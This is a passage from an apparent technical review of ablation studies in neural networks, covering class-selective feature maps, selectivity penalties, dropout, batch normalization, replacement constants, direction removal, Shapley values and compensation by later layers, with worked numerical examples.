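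In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations were about equally selective whatever the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty may have less effect so close to the output. This makes sense, because a ResNet calculates each class score as a weighted sum of its last maps. If the network classifies well, those sums must be selective for particular classes, even if no single map is.

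### Why late maps can still matter

The exception matters because Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues deleted maps from the last convolutional layer. A penalty can spread class information over more maps in that part of the network, but the information must still be present in some form.

Leavitt and Morcos also applied the penalty to only a few layers at a time. Penalizing the first three layers raised accuracy in ResNet18 and had little or no effect in ResNet20. Penalizing the last three lowered ResNet20's accuracy. It raised ResNet18's by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak. They concluded that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

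These results are compatible with the large drops in accuracy on single classes. Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues showed by deletion that their trained networks relied on particular maps, but not that every accurate scene classifier must have such maps. The networks trained with a penalty are evidence that other solutions exist, though they don't establish what an ordinary network does with the selective maps it has learned.

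A network with a mean index of 0.22 could also still have many highly selective maps. The networks with a mean near 0.01 are better evidence that a network can work with almost none, but they performed slightly worse and had to recognize only ten classes.

Deleting class-relevant maps in penalized networks would test how closely the two kinds of result are connected. If the penalty spreads each class over more maps, deleting a class's top 20 maps should harm that class less and the others more. In Network B, an extreme case of this pattern, deleting map 1 harms every class except class 1.

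### Training maps to serve particular classes

A network can have more selective maps without being less accurate. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained the last convolutional layer so that each map served only one or a few classes. In one epoch out of three, they multiplied each map by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that depended on the image's true class. The network learned the gates along with its weights, and a penalty kept most gates low, so the network had to recognize each class from the few maps with high gates. They used no gates in the other epochs or during testing.

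On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 trained with gates was 91.92% accurate, compared with 91.69% for one trained normally. The difference is 23 of the 10,000 test images, so the two were about equally accurate. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 trained with gates was 67.8% accurate, compared with 69.8% for one trained normally.

Liang and colleagues then deleted the maps most closely tied to airplanes from both CIFAR-10 networks. The network trained with gates could no longer recognize airplanes, but the normal one still could. They explain that the other maps in the gated network respond mainly to other classes and cannot replace the deleted ones.

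The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because they chose which maps to delete differently in each network. In the gated network, they deleted the maps whose gates for airplanes were above 0.5. In the normal network, they deleted the 10% of maps that were most active for airplanes, but Leino and colleagues found that activity is a poor guide to which neurons matter. Deleting the maps whose removal does the most damage, as Bau and colleagues did, might also have destroyed the normal network's recognition of airplanes.

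Even so, training can clearly make a class more dependent on a small group of maps without a large loss of accuracy. This seems to conflict with the harm that Leavitt and Morcos found, even when they rewarded selectivity only in the last three layers, but the methods differ. Rewarding a high selectivity index pushes every map towards a single class, while the gates let similar classes share maps and leave two-thirds of the training unchanged.

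### Selectivity in the first epochs

If networks can do without much of their selectivity, it is unclear why they learn it. To investigate this, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues studied how selectivity changes during training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and measured the selectivity of the maps in each of the four modules.

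Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last, with a mean index of about 0.7. As described earlier, deleting selective maps from the earlier modules also did more damage at the beginning of training than later.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the first three modules, starting at different times. They used α = −20, far beyond the range in which Leavitt and Morcos had found little harm.

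| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training onward | Much lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Little or none |
| Only during the first four epochs | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

They concluded that selectivity early in training is critical to a network's success. The last row suggests a weaker conclusion, since a network that missed the early rise in selectivity could still catch up once the penalty ended. Early selectivity seems to speed up learning, but to be essential only if the penalty continues. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy.

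The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. With α = −1, applying the penalty from the beginning of training made little difference. A delayed penalty with α = −20 did little harm, but Ranadive and colleagues had exempted the last module, where selective maps remain important throughout training. Leavitt and Morcos penalized all the convolutional layers, which may be partly why strong penalties did more harm in their networks.

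Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective maps are a temporary shortcut. Early in training, the activity in the first and last modules is unusually similar, and the network behaves almost linearly. At this stage, late layers might make crude decisions by reusing class-selective maps from earlier layers. By this account, many selective maps in the earlier modules of a trained network are left over from when they were more useful. They offer this as speculation and did not test it directly.

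### Dropout

Some common training methods change how much a network relies on individual maps, although that is not their main purpose. Dropout, for example, sets random units to zero at every training step, which trains the network to work with units missing.

Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, using either true or shuffled labels. Every network kept almost all its training accuracy until the share of deleted neurons reached its dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. Networks trained on true labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout rate, so dropout was not the main source of their robustness.

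Morcos and colleagues argue that a memorizing network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several neurons, but that training doesn't encourage more copies than the dropout requires. Suppose that classifying an image takes 20 pieces of memorized information, each stored in five neurons. If 30% of neurons are missing, each piece has a 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, chance of being lost, and all 20 survive 95% of the time. They survive only 53% of the time if half the neurons are missing, and 2.5% of the time if 70% are. The accuracy curve can therefore stay flat while enough copies remain and then fall steeply.

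Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to whole feature maps, silencing a random half of the conv5 maps for each batch while training an AlexNet on Places. When they then deleted single conv5 maps from the trained network, the largest drop in accuracy for any one class was much smaller than in the original AlexNet. Fewer of the maps matched a visual concept. The network had spread its information about each class over many maps. Its overall accuracy was 2% lower than the original's.

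In conv4, by contrast, deleting a single map did more damage to the worst-hit class than in the original network. Zhou and colleagues regard this as compensation for the change in conv5. Dropout had moved part of the specialization to an earlier layer. A researcher who tested only conv5 would have concluded that the network no longer depended much on specialized maps.

Dropout may change what a network relies on more than it changes the information in the remaining units, since dropout made little difference when Nanda and colleagues trained new classifiers on random subsets of neurons. But they studied the second-to-last layer of other networks, so the comparison with conv5 is indirect.

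### Batch normalization

Batch normalization also makes networks more robust to deletion, even though it does not silence any units. Morcos and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without it, using four networks of each kind and ten random deletion orders per network. The networks with batch normalization consistently kept their accuracy through more deletions.

Their maps also had a lower selectivity index but higher mutual information. One possible reason is the constant that batch normalization adds before the ReLU. If the constant is positive, a map can stay partly active for images outside its preferred class. This lowers the index and can preserve differences between those images that the ReLU would otherwise set to zero.

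Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, and accuracy stayed about the same. In every layer, deleting a single map did less damage to the worst-hit class than in the original network, whereas dropout in conv5 had moved specialization from one layer to another. Two networks with the same task and nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much a class depends on any one map.

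## What the method of ablation can hide or create

The damage from an ablation depends on the experiment as well as on the network. An experimenter can replace a map's activity with a constant other than zero, and a layer's activity can vary along directions that don't correspond to any single map. The result also depends on which other maps remain and how later layers respond.

### Zero or the mean

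Morcos and colleagues tested two ways of ablating feature maps in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They fixed growing numbers of maps either at zero or at their mean activity, calculated separately for each position in the map. Using the means did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this consistently in fully connected networks. In networks trained with dropout, replacing activations with zero did less damage than replacing them with their mean, especially in the second layer. In networks trained with weight decay, using the mean sometimes did less damage. The activation function and the order of deletion also affected the result.

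Fixing a neuron's activation at a constant *a* is equivalent to removing the neuron and adding the product of *a* and the corresponding outgoing weight to each bias in the next layer. Fixing it at zero leaves those biases unchanged, while fixing it at its mean adds the neuron's average contribution to them. Ghorbani and Zou chose the mean because it preserves the average signal that a layer passes to the next.

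Fixing deleted maps at their mean activity can still create a pattern that the network never encounters with real images. Suppose 200 maps are each active for a random 5% of images, with an activity of 10. A typical image then activates about ten of them and leaves 190 silent. Fixing all 200 at zero gives the right value for those 190, while fixing them at their mean of 0.5 gives the right value for none, and no real image produces 200 weakly active maps. This may be why fixing maps at zero did less damage than fixing them at their mean in Morcos and colleagues' networks. Zero has a further advantage in networks trained with dropout, because their later layers have already learned to work with silenced units.

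### The constant that batch normalization leaves

Setting a filter's weights and bias to zero does not always set its map to zero. In a trained network, batch normalization converts each sum z into

γ·(z − m)/s + β

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sums, stored from training, and γ and β are learned. With the filter's weights and bias at zero, z is zero everywhere, and the result is

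β − γ·m/s

For example, if γ = 1, β = 0.5, s = 2 and m = −3, the result is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the "deleted" map has an activity of 2 at every position of every image. This is unusually high, because the intact map exceeds 2 only where its sum is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, which happens at about 7% of positions if the sums follow a bell curve. If m were 3, the result would be −1, and the ReLU would set it to zero.

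Setting γ and β to zero as well, or zeroing the map after the ReLU, avoids leaving a constant behind. Morcos and colleagues ablated activity instead of weights, so their deletions did not leave one.

Zhou and colleagues set weights and biases to zero and don't describe any adjustment for batch normalization. This doesn't affect their results for the bed map, because that AlexNet had no batch normalization, but it could affect their results for ResNet18 and for the AlexNet to which they added it. If batch normalization turned the deleted maps into nonzero constants, part of the difference between networks with and without it came from the method of deletion.

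### Damage without lost information

Ablation can do damage even when the remaining maps contain all the information the network needs. Suppose a network separates ski resorts from forests, and its snow map has an activity of 4 for every ski resort and 0 for every forest. The lead of "ski resort" over "forest" is

2·snow − 4 + e

where e is evidence from the other maps, +1 for ski resorts and −1 for forests. The table shows the lead when the snow map is fixed at different constants. A positive lead means that the network predicts "ski resort".

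| Snow map | Lead for a ski resort | Lead for a forest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | −5 | 100% |
| Fixed at 0 | −3 | −5 | 50% |
| Fixed at 2 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Fixed at 4 | 5 | 3 | 50% |

Deleting the snow map makes the network misclassify every ski resort, although e alone is enough to tell ski resorts from forests. Deletion sets the map to zero, its normal value for a forest, so every image gets the same snow signal as a forest. Fixing the map at 2 removes just as much information but favours neither class.

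Li and Janson (2024) call these two effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion here means the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's activity with the constant that does the least damage:

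a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of loss(output with the component fixed at a, intact output)

The replacement constant starts at the mean and is adjusted by gradient descent, while the rest of the network stays unchanged. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. This includes randomly drawn replacements, because their expected loss is an average of the losses for individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

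Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. They ablated attention heads, which pass information between words, and the blocks of neurons that follow them. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero or mean ablation therefore came from the choice of constant.

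Those percentages may not apply to feature maps, because zero is a common value for a map after a ReLU, while the output of an attention head has no such natural default. Even the best constant can mislead the network if every possible value strongly suggests some kind of input. It may also make the network rely on a mechanism it doesn't normally use for the task.

Another way to detect damage that isn't caused by lost information is to compare the ablation with an arbitrary disturbance of the same size. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) did this with whole blocks of image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its mean, then compared the damage with the damage from applying the same change with its channels shuffled. The shuffled change had the same size and entered at the same place, but no longer matched what the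 block had computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with Mamba blocks, the real ablations lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the controls lowered it by 0.016 points more. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, but in the first layer the control lowered it by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4. Shuffling can put large values into channels that normally have small ones, so the control can itself disrupt the model.

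### Deleting a direction instead of a map

Zhou and colleagues used a related control to check whether deleting a feature map damages particular classes because the map is special, or whether removing any direction of activity from the layer would do the same.

At each position, the values of a layer's n maps form a vector x. To remove a direction u, a vector of length 1, an experimenter subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

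x′ = x − (u·x)u

Deleting a map is the special case where u has a 1 for that map and a 0 for every other. Zhou and colleagues instead rotated the layer's activity at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated the result back. Without the deletion, the two rotations cancel, so accuracy is unchanged.

In a layer with 256 maps, a random direction typically has a weight of about 1/16 on each map, so removing it changes every map slightly. In conv5 of AlexNet and the last block of ResNet18, removing random directions damaged the worst-hit class less than deleting maps did. It also reduced overall accuracy less, but that difference was very small.

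The comparison is fair on average because rotation preserves lengths, so the squared activity removed by all the random directions together equals that removed by all the maps together. But single maps can be far more active than average, which could explain some of the largest class drops. Removing a random direction can also make a map's value negative, which a ReLU never does. For two maps with values 3 and 4, removing the direction that weights them equally gives −0.5 and 0.5. These unfamiliar values should increase the damage, yet removing random directions still did less damage than removing maps. The control is therefore good evidence that these networks store class information in individual maps more than in arbitrary mixtures of them.

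Some mixtures may still matter more than any single map. Suppose 100 maps carry the same signal, and a class score depends on their average. Deleting one map removes 1% of the signal, while removing the direction that weights all 100 maps equally removes all of it. A random direction is very unlikely to be close to this equal-weight direction.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports this pattern in a language model with 125 million parameters and unusual units that combine two signals as "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit distinguished common function words, such as "the", from content words. Deleting it changed the loss by less than 0.001. Removing the direction for the same distinction from the whole output of the first layer raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction related to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

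The two experiments do not conflict, because Zhou and colleagues compared maps with random directions, while Oskin chose directions that matched a known feature. Oskin's ratios may make the damage look larger than it is, since removing one random direction from a layer with hundreds probably does very little. But they show that a feature can matter even when the network does not need the unit that seems to represent it.

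Removing a direction sometimes guarantees damage. In a network with a simple output stage, removing the direction given by a class's own weights makes the weighted sum for that class zero for every image, so the network can no longer use the maps to score that class, whatever it has learned. Removing a direction is informative only if the experimenter chooses it another way or removes it early enough that later layers could do without it.

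### Averaging over which other units are present

Single deletions test a unit only while all the others are present. The Shapley value, given earlier as an average over orders, can also be written as an average over every possible set of other units:

φ(k) = (1/n)·Σ [V(S with k) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that exclude unit k, V is performance when only the units in a given set are working, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S| that exclude k. Each set size therefore has equal weight.

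Take two units, A and B, either of which is enough for full performance, like the two snow maps in the earlier example. Set V to 1 for full performance and to 0 when neither unit works. Deleting either unit alone changes nothing, but each has a Shapley value of ½:

φ(A) = ½·[V(A) − V(neither)] + ½·[V(A and B) − V(B)] = ½·1 + ½·0 = ½

However, the Shapley value does not show that the units are backups. The table compares this pair with two others that have the same total performance.

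| Relationship | V with one unit | Damage from deleting one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Each contributes half | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Only the single deletions distinguish the three cases. A Shapley value much larger than the damage from deleting the unit alone suggests that the unit has backups, while a much smaller value suggests that it depends on other units.

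Backups can also have low Shapley values. Ten interchangeable units would each get only a tenth of the credit. Even two backups may get little credit in a large network that soon stops working as units are removed. Suppose it fails once a random fifth of its units are gone. Whichever backup is removed second gets credit only if both are in that first fifth, which happens in 4% of removal orders. Each backup therefore gets about 0.02 instead of 0.5, even though deleting both from the otherwise intact network would still be disastrous.

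Shapley values are additive across performance measures, so a feature map's Shapley value for overall accuracy is an average of its values for each class. This average can hide the map's importance to one class.

Ghorbani and Zou also tested whether dropout makes networks depend less on particular filters. They trained two versions of SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, to classify faces by gender, one with a 50% dropout rate for its filters. The dropout version was 95.0% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the other, and its filters' Shapley values were closer to zero. It tolerated losing almost half its filters when the least valuable were removed first. But removing the 30 most valuable filters ruined its performance, so even with dropout it relied on a small group.

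### Compensation by later layers

Deleting a map can't change the other maps in its layer, because they don't receive its activity, but later layers can respond to the deletion in ways that offset some of the damage. In language models, researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout.

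In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a well-known example in GPT-2 small, using the same naming task as Li and Janson. Three attention heads normally help supply the correct name. The model originally favored that name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and removing all three heads changed the margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing those eight as well did 1.9 times the total damage from removing each of these heads separately.

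Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in every measurement of single units in the intact network. They therefore extended pairwise deletion to groups, removing the three main heads and measuring how much this increased the effect of ablating each remaining head. By this measure, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

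They then removed the three main heads again, but froze the original outputs of the heads their method had identified. The model's preference for the correct name fell sharply, which is direct evidence that those heads had been compensating for the removed ones.

Compensation can occur without a dormant unit switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of it comes from "counterweights", units that already oppose the deleted signal in the intact network. Deleting the signal also removes this opposition, so the total damage is smaller than the signal's direct contribution.

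The next table compares a counterweight with a true backup. An early unit adds its signal directly to a class score, and the rest of the network adds 5. The counterweight contributes −0.4 times the signal. The backup contributes max(0, 8 − 2·signal), which is zero unless the signal is below 4.

| Early unit's signal | 10 (intact) | 5 | 0 (deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight's contribution | −4 | −2 | 0 |
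| Score with the counterweight | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Backup's contribution | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Score with the backup | 15 | 10 | 13 |

The early unit directly contributes 10 to the score in both networks, but deleting it lowers the score by only 6 in the first and 2 in the second. Freezing the later unit at its original value raises the loss to 10 in both. Freezing can thus reveal that the later unit compensates, but not whether it is a counterweight or a backup. Reducing the early unit's signal in steps can show which it is, because a counterweight responds in proportion to the signal, while a backup responds only when the signal falls below a threshold.

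In four language models that judged whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in one or two key neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a reliable linear response, and 52 of the 68 opposed the signal. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small on the naming task, and seven were counterweights. Some of the heads that seem to become active after a deletion may therefore not have been dormant before it. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for their connection with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for components in general.

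In other networks, compensation can depend on where the damage occurs. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes ablating layers of models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often fell immediately after the missing layer and recovered in later layers. In the TabPFN family of models, it typically did not recover when the missing layer was early.

Kousar and Zia's results suggest that blocks in vision networks can also compensate for each other. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size to the same blocks lowered it by only 7.8 points, even when they were aligned with one another as in the real ablation. Most of the damage therefore came from losing what the blocks had computed together.

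None of these experiments deleted maps from an ordinary convolutional network. In a network with a simple output stage, no ReLUs follow the last convolutional layer, so later layers cannot compensate for a deletion there. Later layers could compensate in AlexNet and VGG-16, where fully connected layers follow the maps that Zhou et al. and Bau et al. deleted.

### Necessary and sufficient maps

Deletion can also hide a map's importance even when nothing compensates for its loss. Suppose a network's score for "ski resort" minus its score for "forest" is snow + slopes − 2, where snow and slopes are the activities of two maps. Both activities are 3 for a ski resort image and 0 for a forest image, so the difference is 4 for the ski resort and −2 for the forest. Deleting either map reduces the ski resort image's difference to 1, so the prediction is still correct. But copying one map's activity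 from the ski resort image into the forest image raises the forest image's difference to 1, and the network classifies it as a ski resort.

Copying activity in this way is called activation patching. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities. If a component adds its contribution directly to a score, patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs. Ablation changes it by the component's whole contribution on one input, and the size of either change does not limit the size of the other.

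The opposite case is a map with an activity of 5 for every image. Patching it does nothing, because the map has the same value for both images. Deleting it removes a constant that was present when the later layers were trained, which could change many predictions even though the map carries no information about the image.

### What a small or large drop permits

If replacing a feature map with a constant doesn't hurt performance, the network can do as well on the tested images without that map's image-to-image variation, provided the other maps are present. It doesn't matter which constant was used, because one harmless constant is enough to show this. The result doesn't show that the map is unused, that another map carries the same information, or that the network could lose other maps at the same time.

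A large drop in performance when a map is set to zero shows that the trained network needs something other than zero from that map. It may need the map's information about the image, or only a constant within the map's usual range. A drop measured with a single constant is therefore weaker evidence of lost information than a drop that remains with the constant that reduces performance least. The following table lists tests that could distinguish these explanations.

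| Result | Possible explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | The map is idle | Delete it after removing various sets of other maps | Still no effect |
| No drop | Other maps back it up | Delete it after removing the suspected backups | Damage appears |
| No drop | Later units compensate | Freeze those units at their original activity | Damage appears |
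| No drop | Many maps share its signal | Remove the shared direction | More damage than from random directions |
| No drop | Gains and losses cancel | Count changed predictions in each class | Many changes in both directions |
| Large drop | Zero misleads later layers | Try other constants | The damage mostly disappears |
| Large drop | Any disturbance would do it | Make an equally large random change | Similar damage |
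| Large drop | Chance influenced the choice of map or class | Measure the damage on new images | The drop shrinks |
| Large drop | The map had information that the others lack | Use the best constant, then retrain the output stage | The drop remains |

The freezing test works only if the experimenter freezes selected units, because freezing every unit in a later layer would restore the original output and hide the damage.

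Bau and colleagues' large drop in accuracy for ski resorts is unlikely to come from choosing maps that happened to suit the test images, because they chose the 20 maps on separate images. A general disturbance of the network is also unlikely, because it would have lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points. But they tried replacing the maps' values only with zero, which may be close to the value that a snow map has for a snowless scene.

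Using the mean would hardly change that test. A map with an activity of 10 for ski resorts and 0 for the other 364 classes has a mean of about 0.03. The best constant for all 365 classes would probably also be close to zero, since a higher one could cause errors in the other 364. The same problem affects Ghorbani and Zou's class-specific filters, even though they used means. A fairer test would choose the constants using images of which half show the target class, then measure balanced accuracy on new images.
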